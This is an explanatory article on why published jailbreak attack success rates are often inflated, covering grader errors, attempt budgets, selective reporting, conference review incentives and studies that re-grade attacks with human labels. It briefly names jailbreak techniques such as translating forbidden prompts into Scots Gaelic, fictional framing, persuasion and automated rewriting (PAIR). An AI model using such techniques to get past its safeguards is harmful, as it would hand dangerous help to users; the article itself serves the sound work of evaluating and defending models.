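# Publication incentives and inflated jailbreak success rates

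## What a jailbreak paper reports and how it gets published

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers publish jailbreaks to show developers how their safeguards fail, much as computer-security researchers publish software flaws. The literature grew quickly. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 works from the twelve months to April 2024.

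Papers that propose a new jailbreak usually lead with one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test requests on which the attack worked. The headline rate is the single ASR that appears in the abstract or the main results table. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) observed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this rate is often close to 100%, and thought it "perhaps more common than not" that jailbreak developers substantially exaggerate how well their attacks work. Model developers and other researchers use these rates to decide which weaknesses to fix first and which attacks to test a defence against, so an exaggerated rate can misdirect their effort.

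### How an attack gets its score

Researchers start with a list of forbidden prompts, which are requests that the model under attack (the victim model) is supposed to refuse. They apply the attack, usually by rewriting each prompt or adding text to it, though some attacks change the model's settings instead. They then send the prompts to the victim model, and a grader, which may be a program or a person, decides which responses count as successes. The paper reports the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded.

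The choice of prompts affects the result. Souly and colleagues reviewed commonly used prompt sets and found many repeated requests. In AdvBench, a popular set, 24 of the 520 prompts are requests for bomb-making instructions. They also found questions that nobody could answer and questions that models do not refuse. One set includes a request for ideas for using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and OpenAI's GPT-4 readily answered it. An attack tested on such a prompt is counted as a success even though the model would have answered without it.

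An ASR alone doesn't show how often models would have given unsafe responses without the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) put the same requests to eight models with and without known attacks. Unsafe responses made up 11.08% of the total without an attack and 18.65% with one.

The usual formula for ASR, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give it in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, is in essence

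$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of forbidden prompts, $q_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $y_{it}$ is the victim model's response to it on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the grader, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. $K$ is the attempt budget, the maximum number of responses the attack may draw for each prompt. If 40 of 50 prompts have at least one successful response, the ASR is 80%.

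The ASR's denominator is the number of prompts. Suppose the attempt budget was five and the model produced all 250 responses to 50 prompts. If only 40 responses passed, one for each of 40 prompts, then 16% of responses succeeded but the ASR is 80%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed.

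A larger budget therefore raises the ASR of an unchanged attack. If every attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of $p = 0.01$, where the chance is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. Many real attacks revise the prompt after each failure, so their attempts are not independent and their ASR will not follow this formula exactly.

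### Who decides that a response is a success

Research on adversarial attacks began with classifiers. An attacker slightly alters a photograph of a cat, and the program labels it a dog. The correct label is known in advance, so a short script can count the errors. No such label exists for the text a model writes in response to a jailbreak. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that "harmful" has no formal definition and that measuring success became subjective once the field moved from classifiers to free text. People also struggle to judge harmfulness, because a non-expert often cannot tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

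Ran and colleagues sorted the graders in the literature into four kinds. Keyword matching, which takes the least compute, was the second most common in their review, with 23.1% of uses. It counts any response without a listed refusal phrase (such as "I am sorry") as a success, and each team tends to write its own list. Incoherent or irrelevant responses therefore pass, because they contain no refusal. Nguyen and colleagues found, for example, responses that only translated the request back into English. A false positive is a response that the grader counts as a success but human labellers do not.

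Trained classifiers assign each response a label or a score. Their accuracy is limited by the examples they were trained on, and their errors can lower the measured success rate as well as raise it. Commercial moderation services, for example, screen for offensive content and can miss a successful jailbreak that is calmly worded.

Since 2024, researchers have widely used prompted language models as graders. They give the model the forbidden prompt, the response and written scoring instructions. In the version by Souly and colleagues, a refusal scores 0, and any other response scores from 0 to 1, the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is. Calculating an ASR from these scores requires a cut-off, which Nguyen and colleagues set at 0.5. The method is fast and cheap, but Rando and colleagues consider it circular to have another language model judge harm when harm is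 undefined, and Maple and colleagues report that their model graders tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

Human labelling comes closest to a ground truth, but it is slow and can be expensive. One team in the review by Ran and colleagues paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. Researchers who adjust an attack many times before publication can hardly have people label the outputs of every version.

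As a compromise, researchers validate the grader by having people label a sample of responses like those in the study and comparing the labels with the grader's results. Precision is the share of responses graded as successes that the labellers also count as successes. Recall is the share of the labellers' successes that are also graded as successes. If the labellers accept 25 of the 40 passing responses from the attack with 40 passes on 50 prompts, and find no successes among the other 10, precision is 62.5% and recall is 100%. The corrected ASR is 50%, so the reported 80% is inflated by 30 percentage points.

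Whether a success rate is inflated depends on what the paper claims. Keyword matching may be enough to support the claim that a model failed to refuse 80% of prompts, but the claim that the attack extracted harmful help on 80% of prompts would overstate what the same data show.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for the simplest case, with one response per prompt and constant error rates. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $r$ the grader's recall, and $f$ the share of failed responses that it wrongly passes. Then

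$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = r\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

With invented values of $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, an attack that truly works on 10% of prompts has an expected ASR of 27.5%, while one that works on 90% has an expected ASR of 87.5%. A lenient grader inflates the ASR of weak attacks the most because they fail more often, which gives it more failures to misjudge as successes, so authors with a weak attack would lose the most from a better grader.

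### From preprint to press

Authors often post the paper as a preprint, on a public server and without peer review, before submitting it to a conference. Places at the largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are scarce. The main programme of NeurIPS 2025 accepted about one submission in four.

Under its 2027 author guidelines, ICLR allows preprints and asks for the abstract five days before the full paper, because reviewers use abstracts to bid for the papers they want to review. ICML has used the same kind of bidding. A reviewer can therefore choose a paper for its headline success rate before any description of the grader is available.

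An ICLR submission typically gets three to five reviewers, who write comments and give numerical scores, including an overall rating. ICML 2025 reviewers chose an overall recommendation on a five-step scale from "strong accept" to "reject". NeurIPS 2026 asks reviewers to weigh quality, clarity, significance and originality. None of these general criteria mentions graders or human labels, but grader validation would fall under quality, where reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims. A high ASR is most relevant to significance, where reviewers' questions include whether the submission handles a difficult task better than previous work.

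The rules also limit what reviewers have to read. ICLR caps the main text of a submission at nine pages and allows appendices of any length, which reviewers are not required to read. It encourages authors to submit code and reviewers to look at it, but requires neither. ICML had a similar rule for supplementary material in 2025, and the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets has one in 2026. NeurIPS also has authors fill in a checklist, but told reviewers in 2025 that a "no" to some of its questions is typically not grounds for rejection. Including a careful validation study in an appendix may therefore make no difference to whether a paper is accepted.

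ICLR then publishes the reviews and opens a discussion of about two weeks. Authors can reply and revise their papers, and any logged-in reader can comment under their own name. Decisions follow in December. After a paper is accepted, other papers cite it, and journalists may cover it, often relying on little more than the abstract.

| Step | Where readers meet the headline rate | Who could check the grader |
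|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Abstract and main table | The authors beforehand; afterwards any reader, if the authors release responses and grading code |
| Bidding | Abstract | Almost nobody, unless a preprint is already out |
| Review | Abstract and main table | Reviewers, if the supplement contains the responses and they choose to open it |
| Public discussion at ICLR | The paper and its reviews | Reviewers and readers, who can ask for human labels |
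| Acceptance decision | The paper, reviews and replies | Committee members, who can ask whether anyone validated the grader |
| Citation and press | Later papers and news stories | Other researchers, by re-grading saved responses or rerunning the attack |

A proper check requires the saved responses, the exact grader and people to label a sample, and outsiders seldom have all of these. In a literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR are frequently ambiguous and that released code often omits the ASR calculation. They add that many of these problems can't be fixed afterwards unless the original researchers logged their data in fine detail. They ran new experiments because the existing logs were insufficient.

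Some of the secrecy is justified because successful responses may contain dangerous material and the prompts can help attackers. Maple and colleagues withheld their attack prompts and code and reserved the evidence for authorised auditors. The researchers who wrote a paper are nearly always best placed to validate its grader, before they post it.

### Why inflation might persist

Four proposed causes link inflated success rates to this publication process. The most familiar is pressure for novelty. Conferences want original work, and a new attack with a higher success rate than the last one looks original at a glance. A 2025 post on the ICLR Blogposts track argues that the field has become a contest for marginally higher scores. NeurIPS defines originality more broadly, telling reviewers that it does not require a new method and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally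 valuable. But it also sets a high bar for papers in its negative-results category, which might well include a finding that a celebrated attack barely works.

Besides favoring novelty, reviewers rely on headline rates. A reviewer with several papers to judge can compare two percentages in seconds, but assessing two graders takes real work. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls the habit of judging attacks by one figure from one setting "headline-driven evaluation". Weak demand for grader validation would let the habit continue, because authors who measure precision and recall when nobody asks for them spend money and risk a lower success rate. The remaining cause is the low cost of making and testing new variants of an attack. When the cost is low, authors can try many variants and write up the one with the best score, and more papers come out than people are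 willing to check.

Inflation can begin without any of this. Souly and colleagues blame the lack of a standard, high-quality benchmark, which left each team to build its own, while Rando and colleagues blame the difficulty of the problem. A team that copies a keyword list from an earlier project will inflate its success rate without meaning to, and it may keep the list for a good reason, to make its results comparable with the earlier ones.

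So the argument about incentives contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Inflation exists: reported ASRs exceed what validated graders would give for the same stated claims.
2. Incentives help to sustain it.
3. A change of rules would reduce it.

Re-grading can test whether success rates are inflated if someone has also checked the new grader. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks at 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a prompted language model, and they caution that disagreement alone does not show which grader is wrong.

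Even a perfect re-grading study would be weak evidence about incentives, because keyword matching counts irrelevant answers as successes whatever its user hopes to find. To implicate incentives, the evidence has to connect the inflation to rewards, for example by showing that reviewers give better scores to papers with higher headline rates, or that authors skip easy validation because nobody asks for it.

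Whether a validation requirement would lower reported success rates depends only partly on whether incentives inflate them. A requirement could lower the rates even if every inflated figure were an honest mistake, because authors would have to check their results. If incentives are to blame, it could still fail, because authors under pressure may treat it as a formality. Only a comparison of papers written with and without such a requirement can show whether it works.

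## Models of how selecting papers by their numbers inflates them

Success rates can be too high even when everyone involved is honest. The calculations below show how, with illustrative inputs rather than measured ones.

### An imperfect grader

Return to the attack that truly works on 10% of prompts, but halve the grader's false-positive rate from 20% to 10% and leave its recall at 0.95. The expected ASR is still

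$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.185$$

or 18.5%. Nearly half of the reported successes are false, although the grader is right about more than 90% of the responses.

Grading errors can raise or lower the ASR. With this grader, missed successes and false successes cancel out when the true rate is two-thirds, and the reported rate is too low when the true rate is higher.

The calculation assumes that the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same for every attack and victim model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which these rates differ between two models. Both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASR is still 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the grader makes a different mix of errors on each. They suspect that attacks which add strings of nonsense characters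 to a prompt lead models to give more made-up answers, which common graders tend to pass. One attack could then outscore a better one just because the grader wrongly passes more of its responses, and choosing attacks by ASR would partly select for those errors.

### Many attempts at each prompt

Small grading errors add up when an attack gets many attempts. Suppose that an attack never truly works, that the grader wrongly passes 5% of its responses, and that the attempt budget is 20. If the errors are independent, the share of prompts with at least one false success is

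$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An attack that never works would have a reported ASR of about 64%. Nguyen and colleagues describe a milder case, where a 1% error rate and 50 attempts produce a false ASR of about 39.5%.

A careful team could miss this if it labels a few hundred individual responses, finds that the grader correctly rejects 95% of the failures, and decides that the grader is good enough. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the whole procedure that turns many responses into one result per prompt.

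The grader's errors are rarely independent in practice. They may cluster on certain prompts, for instance because the victim model answers one of them with much the same harmless story every time and the grader always passes it. For a given average error rate, this clustering lowers the false ASR. If the grader always errs on 5% of prompts and never on the others, the false ASR stays at 5% however many attempts are made. If the error rate is 10% on half the prompts and zero on the rest, 20 attempts give a false ASR of about 44%.

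Many attacks use a grader's scores to decide how to revise a prompt. If the same grader also decides the final result, the search may drift towards responses that the grader wrongly passes, raising the error rate from one attempt to the next. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge such an overlap in their own experiments, where one language model helped run some of the attacks and also graded the final responses.

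### The best of several equal attacks

A perfect grader would still leave the luck of a small test. Suppose that a team writes ten variants of an attack, each with a true ASR of 50%, and tests each on its own random sample of 50 prompts. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 percentage points. The distribution is close to normal, and the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

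$$0.50 + 1.54 \times 0.071 \approx 0.61$$

The team would report about 61% for an attack that works half the time. The expected best score would be about 68% with 100 variants, but only 53% with ten variants and 500 prompts each.

The scores usually aren't independent here either, because teams test similar variants on the same prompts. They tend to rise and fall together, so the best score is closer to the others. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, the expected best score falls to about 58%.

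The variants may also differ in quality, in which case choosing the highest score makes some sense. Suppose their true rates also have a standard deviation of 7 points. The winner would then score about 65% on average but truly work on about 58% of prompts. The team would have found a better attack but overstated its success rate by about 7 points.

Re-grading the saved responses would not reveal this overstatement, because the grader judged every one of them correctly. Detecting it would require running the winning variant on new prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a variant's score on the prompts used to develop it from its score on new prompts. They cite the measure used for GPTFuzzer, a system that generates jailbreak prompts automatically, as an example of the first, less demanding kind. They also note that the success rate of the best variant generally rises with the number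 of variants tried.

Authors can also choose the grader, the prompt set and the victim model's settings. Unlike the effect of luck, the differences between graders don't shrink as the test gets larger. For the attack that truly works on 10% of prompts, with recall still at 0.95, a grader that wrongly passes 2% of failures would give an expected ASR of 11.3%, while one that passes 30% would give 36.5%. An author who tries both and reports the higher figure more than triples the rate.

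Ten variants, three graders and four settings make 120 possible headline rates. An author can inflate the reported rate without calculating all of them or meaning to mislead anyone, by looking for mistakes after a disappointing score and stopping after a good one.

### A reviewer with a threshold

The model now includes a reviewer who accepts an attack paper only if its reported ASR is at least 60%. This rule is an assumption, and the evidence on peer review has to be checked to see whether real reviewers do anything like this.

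Suppose many teams each submit a single attack with a true ASR of 50%, tested once on 50 prompts with a perfect grader. About 10% of the teams will reach the acceptance threshold by luck, and the average ASR in the accepted papers will be about 62%. The published rates are about 12 points too high on average, even though every team truthfully reported its only result.

The argument extends to attacks of different quality. Each reported rate is $R = \alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the true rate and $\varepsilon$ is the error. If the errors don't depend on the true rates, the average error will be higher among accepted papers than among submissions, because a positive error helps a paper reach the threshold. If the average error among submissions is zero or more, published rates will then exceed true rates on average.

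The assumption matters because grading errors do depend on an attack's true success rate. With an acceptance threshold of, say, 85%, most accepted papers might describe attacks so strong that an imperfect grader understates their success rates. The prediction is most likely to hold for moderately successful attacks and small tests.

The inflation compounds when authors also select their results. A single variant with a true ASR of 50% has a 10% chance of scoring at least 60% on 50 prompts, but a team that independently tests ten such variants has a 66% chance that at least one will. If reviewers expect each new attack to beat the previous record, a lucky score also raises the threshold for later papers, and an equally strong attack with an accurately measured ASR would look weaker.

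### The opposite incentive in defence papers

A defence paper proposes a safeguard, tests known attacks against the protected model and reports the ASR that remains, so a lower ASR makes the result more impressive. If a team tries ten equally good defences that each leave a true ASR of 50%, again with 50 prompts each, the expected lowest score is about 39%. A reviewer who accepts only papers with a low remaining ASR will also favour results that are too low by chance. Published defence papers should therefore understate the success of attacks, the opposite of the bias in attack papers.

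This contrast between attack and defence papers could help to separate the effect of incentives from that of habit. If authors copy lenient graders from one another, ASRs should be too high in both kinds of paper. If authors keep whatever makes their own work look good, ASRs should be too high in attack papers and too low in defence papers. Defence authors would gain from graders that miss successes, small attempt budgets and attacks not adapted to the defence.

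It would not be a clean test, because defence authors may run attacks poorly for lack of practice, whatever the rewards. A lenient grader can also make a defence look better than it is. For example, keyword matching counts an unprotected model's rambling answers as successful jailbreaks but not a protected model's stock refusals, so the defence seems to have stopped attacks that weren't working anyway.

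Researchers who propose a new attack have a similar conflict of interest when they test earlier attacks for comparison, because the new attack looks better if the earlier ones score low. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the new attack could draw 392 responses per prompt, while the older attack could draw only one.

### When to stop trying

Researchers in economics and other fields have modeled similar problems, in which publication rewards certain results. McCloskey and Michaillat (2022), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, model p-hacking, the practice of repeating or adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. In their model, a researcher collects a sample, tests it, and then either submits the best result so far or collects another sample. A significant result brings a larger reward, and a deadline arrives at a random time. The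 researcher's best strategy is to continue until a result is significant or time runs out.

A stricter standard of significance gives researchers a reason to run more tests, so a correction based on the number they run now would be too weak. McCloskey and Michaillat calculate a standard that still works after researchers adapt to it. Using evidence on how often studies in the social and medical sciences reach completion, they conclude that researchers should test at about one-fifth of the desired significance level. For a common two-sided test at the 5% level, the test statistic would have to exceed 2.57 instead of 1.96. This rule still keeps false positives below the intended rate if successive tests overlap, for example because the researcher pools the data.

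The stopping rule is a good description of what a jailbreak team could do, and it shows why it matters that attempts take little time and effort. In the earlier example, the attacks have a true ASR of 50% and the reviewer wants 60%. If a team has an 80% chance of finishing each variant before the deadline, it has about a 29% chance of reaching the threshold. If the chance of finishing each variant is 99%, the team has a 91% chance of reaching the threshold, even though the reward for a high score is the same.

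The proposed correction is harder to apply to jailbreak research. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which specifies what the results would look like if there were no effect. Jailbreak researchers have no agreed equivalent. The closest might be the ASR of the unmodified prompts, measured with the same attempt budget and grader, a baseline that Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

### What a journal should tolerate

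Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, ask which results a journal should publish if it knows that researchers may exaggerate. In their model, the researcher sees the true result and can add a bias that the journal cannot observe. A larger bias brings a larger penalty, such as a greater risk to the researcher's reputation. Readers have limited attention and take published results at face value.

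If the journal publishes everything above a fixed cut-off, researchers whose results fall just short will add enough bias to reach it, and reported results will bunch at the cut-off. The journal could remove this incentive by publishing results below the cut-off with a probability that rises gradually to 1. But it would then publish many results that don't deserve readers' attention. The best rule in the model combines this gradual rise with a higher cut-off.

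Some researchers still exaggerate under the best rule. The journal accepts this because slight exaggeration does readers very little harm, while rejecting the paper would deprive them of a useful finding.

Jagadeesan and Viviano also consider requiring a study design that researchers cannot manipulate, such as an experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance. If such a study is cheap for the researcher, the journal should require it. If it is expensive, researchers will do it only when they have a good chance of publication, so the journal must publish more unremarkable results to get them to do it. Above a certain cost, the journal does better to allow studies that researchers can manipulate.

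On this reasoning, whether conferences should require grader validation depends partly on how much human labels cost compared with the reward of publication, and on how easily authors can exaggerate. Jagadeesan and Viviano prove that tolerating bias is the better policy if the journal's extra loss from supporting the expensive study exceeds $1/c^2$, where $c$ is how much each unit of bias hurts the researcher. If using a lenient grader carries almost no risk to an author's reputation, $c$ is close to zero and $1/c^2$ is very large, so their result would give little support for tolerating unchecked graders.

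The model better describes an author who switches graders after seeing a low score than one who unthinkingly copies a keyword list. It also assumes a trusting audience, which fits journalists better than specialists, who may already discount a claim of nearly 100% success.

### Selection without strategy

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats or changes methods to get ahead. The laboratories test hypotheses, 10% of which are true, and publish every new positive finding but no new negative ones. Each laboratory has its own level of effort, and more effort lowers its false-positive rate but slows its work. As old laboratories close, new ones copy the methods of successful laboratories with small random changes.

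Each laboratory starts out detecting 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirming 5% of false ones. When Smaldino and McElreath held the detection rate constant and let effort vary, effort declined over the generations and false findings multiplied. By their formulas, a laboratory at the lowest level of effort would wrongly confirm 67% of false hypotheses and publish almost nine times as many new findings as a laboratory at the starting level. 88% of its new findings would be false, compared with 36% at the starting level.

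Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times what the original laboratory had gained from the finding. Careful laboratories could do better on average under these conditions, but new laboratories copied the few careless ones that escaped detection by luck, because those had the best records.

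For evidence outside the simulation, they looked at statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. In 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, average power to detect small effects was 24%, and it showed no sign of improving despite decades of complaints. They call their empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive, because it can't show how the poor methods spread.

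Jailbreak research has something like this inheritance, because teams reuse the graders and prompt sets of earlier papers. A grader that produces high scores could spread through well-known papers even if nobody chose it for that reason. But the simulation depends on many generations of laboratories, and the jailbreak literature is only a few years old, so the spread would have to come mostly from teams copying earlier papers. Weak results also have more outlets than in the model, since a low ASR can be the main finding of a defence paper or a critical evaluation.

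Models do not always predict this decline. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) changed the model so that effort could also help a laboratory choose better hypotheses. Effort still fell when every hypothesis had the same fixed chance of being true, whether 1% or 25%. But when laboratories could raise the chance from 1% towards 25% by working harder, effort increased and the false-positive rate stayed close to its minimum. A laboratory that cut corners would choose worse hypotheses, and since it still tested them fairly strictly, it would have fewer positive results to publish. In this version, a field can settle into either high or low effort, depending on where it starts.

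Understanding why safeguards fail might protect jailbreak research in the same way, if it leads to attacks that actually work more often. But Stewart and Plotkin use a single level of effort for both choosing and testing hypotheses, while a jailbreak team can work hard on its attack and still grade the responses with a keyword list.

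## Experiments that grade or run the same attacks differently

The calculations above used invented error rates. Researchers have measured real ones by having people label responses that automatic graders had also scored. They have also rerun attacks with different settings to see how much the ASR changes.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported an ASR of 43% for an attack that only translated forbidden prompts into Scots Gaelic. Its example was a shortened response in which GPT-4 seemed to start explaining how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the responses in full. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and the bomb-making answers contained nothing anyone could act on.

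Souly and colleagues list the translation paper among those that relied on human judgement and among those that counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success, so keyword matching did not necessarily inflate its success rate. Human graders can produce the same inflated figure as a keyword list if they are told to check only whether the model refused.

The failed reproduction is good evidence that the 43% did not measure useful help, but it does not show how much useful help there was. It relied on reading examples and gives no corrected rate to compare with the 43%. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4 between the two experiments.

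### One set of attacks, three graders

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues retested the translation attack along with seven others, using 50 AdvBench prompts and three small models that anyone can download: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. For the translation attack, they used four languages, including Scots Gaelic, and sampled one response in each. They used three graders to judge which attempts succeeded: a keyword list, a trained classifier from an earlier jailbreak paper, and the language model Qwen3-30B, prompted with Souly and colleagues' published scoring instructions.

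Averaged over the three victim models, the ASRs for four of the attacks and for all eight together were:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Placing the request in a fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
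| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the strongest of the eight attacks according to the first two graders and the weakest according to the third. The graders also differed in more than strictness. The trained classifier passed 94 of the 150 translation cases and none of the fictional ones, while the prompted model passed 4 translation cases and 56 fictional ones. Even keyword matching did not always give the highest success rate. It gave the persuasion attack 92% on Vicuna, compared with 100% from the prompted model, presumably because some helpful answers contained a phrase from the refusal list.

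No human labels settle which grader was right, but a partial check by hand narrows the range for the translation attack on Vicuna, which keyword matching scored at 100% and the prompted model at 6%. Nguyen and colleagues looked at one response per prompt, selected from four by a separate scoring model, and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. At most 38% of these responses could therefore be real successes. Keyword matching's figure was clearly far too high, but the true rate could still be several times the prompted model's 6%, and the responses that were not selected might add a few more successes.

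### Graders compared with human labels

Souly and colleagues had people label enough responses to measure the errors directly. They ran 17 attacks on 60 of their forbidden prompts. Few of the attacks worked on their first three victim models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so they added Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. Without it, the sample would have had too few harmful responses to test whether graders could recognise them.

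Five people rated each of 1,361 responses from 1 to 5 for how far the jailbreak had succeeded. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the median for each response. They defined a grader's bias as its average score minus the average human score. For the responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, they also measured how closely each grader's ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other.

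| Grader | Bias | Correlation with human ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| Prompted model asked whether the response refuses | +0.354 | −0.291 |
| Prompted GPT-4 asked how harmful the response is | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| Prompted grader by Souly and colleagues | +0.012 | 0.846 |

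Keyword matching had a bias of almost half the scale, and its ranking of the attacks was no use either. With only 17 attacks, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but a developer who used the keyword scores to decide which attack to defend against first would have had no reason to expect a better result than from choosing at random.

Readers cannot simply subtract the bias of +0.484 from other papers' results, because it depends on how many of the attacks' responses fail without containing a refusal. The comparison may also favour the team's own grader, since the same people wrote its instructions and designed the labelling task. But HarmBench, a public set of forbidden prompts, has a trained grader built by a different team, and that grader had almost the same bias as this one.

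The HarmBench classifier does less well in a later test by Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, which used 596 responses that three annotators each had labelled for HarmBench. Gao compared the majority label with the verdicts of the classifier and of three small general-purpose models, each prompted to say whether the response complied with the harmful request. Working back from the published precision and recall, the annotators counted 270 of the 596 responses as successes, and each grader would have reported the following success rate:

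| Grader | Precision | Recall | Success rate on the same 596 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | – | – | 45.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% |

The classifier overstates the rate by about eight points. All three prompted models understate it, two of them so badly that a paper relying on them would describe a fairly successful set of attacks as a near-total failure. Multiplying an ASR by the grader's precision removes the false positives but doesn't restore the successes that the grader missed. With one response per prompt, the full correction is

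$$\text{true rate} = \text{ASR} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, precision alone would lower the 8.4% to 7.9%, when the human figure is 45.3%.

Gao gave each prompted model one short instruction without trying to improve it, so the low recall may come from the wording as well as the models. The data also favour the classifier, because HarmBench's developers collected these responses to validate it. The prompted graders that Souly and colleagues took from other papers scored responses 0.15 to 0.35 too high, while Gao's missed most of the successes. Knowing only that a paper used a language model as the grader, a reader therefore can't tell whether the reported ASR is likely to be too high or too low.

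### Responses that are hard to grade

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of human labels. The paper argues that researchers use graders on different kinds of material from those the developers validated them on. An attack can distort the style of a response, a different victim model writes differently, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others, such as explicit violence.

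To test this, the researchers took 100 HarmBench requests and four open models, and collected responses to the plain requests and to four attacks. They labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. A response counted as harmful if it at least partly complied, even if its content was wrong or would not work. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

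They then tested four existing graders on 2,746 of the responses, chosen so that half were harmful and guessing would be right half the time. On average, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of the responses that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Adjusting the cut-off for a success did not help. One grader, JailJudge, gives each response a numerical score. On Llama's responses, the chance that it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

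Combining the graders did not solve the problem, because they shared some mistakes. On several requests they agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. Accuracy varied a good deal between requests, and keeping only the 41 requests that the graders judged most accurately raised the average to 70%.

These results seem to contradict the earlier ones, in which the HarmBench classifier had almost no bias or was right nine times in ten. Much of the difference probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their sample. They labelled only responses that another grader, a trained version of the one by Souly and colleagues, had already judged successful. They filtered the responses because some attacks generate up to 10,000 per prompt, and nearly all fail. But this filter removes the plain refusals, which every grader gets right.

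A grader with near-chance accuracy on hard cases is useless for picking out the real jailbreaks among them, but it doesn't necessarily inflate the overall success rate. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 700 are obvious refusals and 300 are hard cases, half of them harmful. A grader that rejects all the refusals and guesses at random on the hard cases will grade about 850 responses correctly, so its accuracy is about 85% on the full set and 50% on the hard cases. Its precision is also about 50%. Yet it will pass about 150 responses, the same number that are harmful, because its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

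*A Coin Flip for Safety* instead estimates inflation by multiplying each attack's ASR by the grader's precision on that attack's responses. This lowered the rates considerably for several attacks and changed the ranking. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest corrected one. That attack relies on very large numbers of attempts, and a single passing response was weak evidence of a real jailbreak, as one would expect if false positives accumulate over many attempts.

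The corrected figures also have weaknesses. Nobody labelled the responses that the first grader rejected, so its recall is unknown, and the correction can only lower an ASR. If the grader misses more successes for some attacks than for others, the corrected ranking could be wrong. Multiplying the ASR by precision suits an attack that stops at its first passing response. If several responses to the same prompt pass, the chance that at least one is real is higher than the precision, as Schwinn and colleagues show in a separate calculation. They therefore recommend collecting several passing responses.

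They also checked whether responses become more harmful as an attack revises its prompts step by step. Human ratings of the labelled responses stayed roughly level from the early steps to the late ones. The researchers acknowledge that the filter again explains part of this, because the early responses in the sample had already passed a grader.

### Answers that get worse under attack

All the labels so far depend on somebody's judgement of a response, and a fluent but wrong answer may fool a person as easily as a program. Souly and colleagues suspected that wrong or empty answers were common because many attacks damage the model's ability to answer. An ordinary jailbreak test can't show this, since a poor answer might also be a partial refusal. They therefore designed two experiments that ruled out refusal as a cause.

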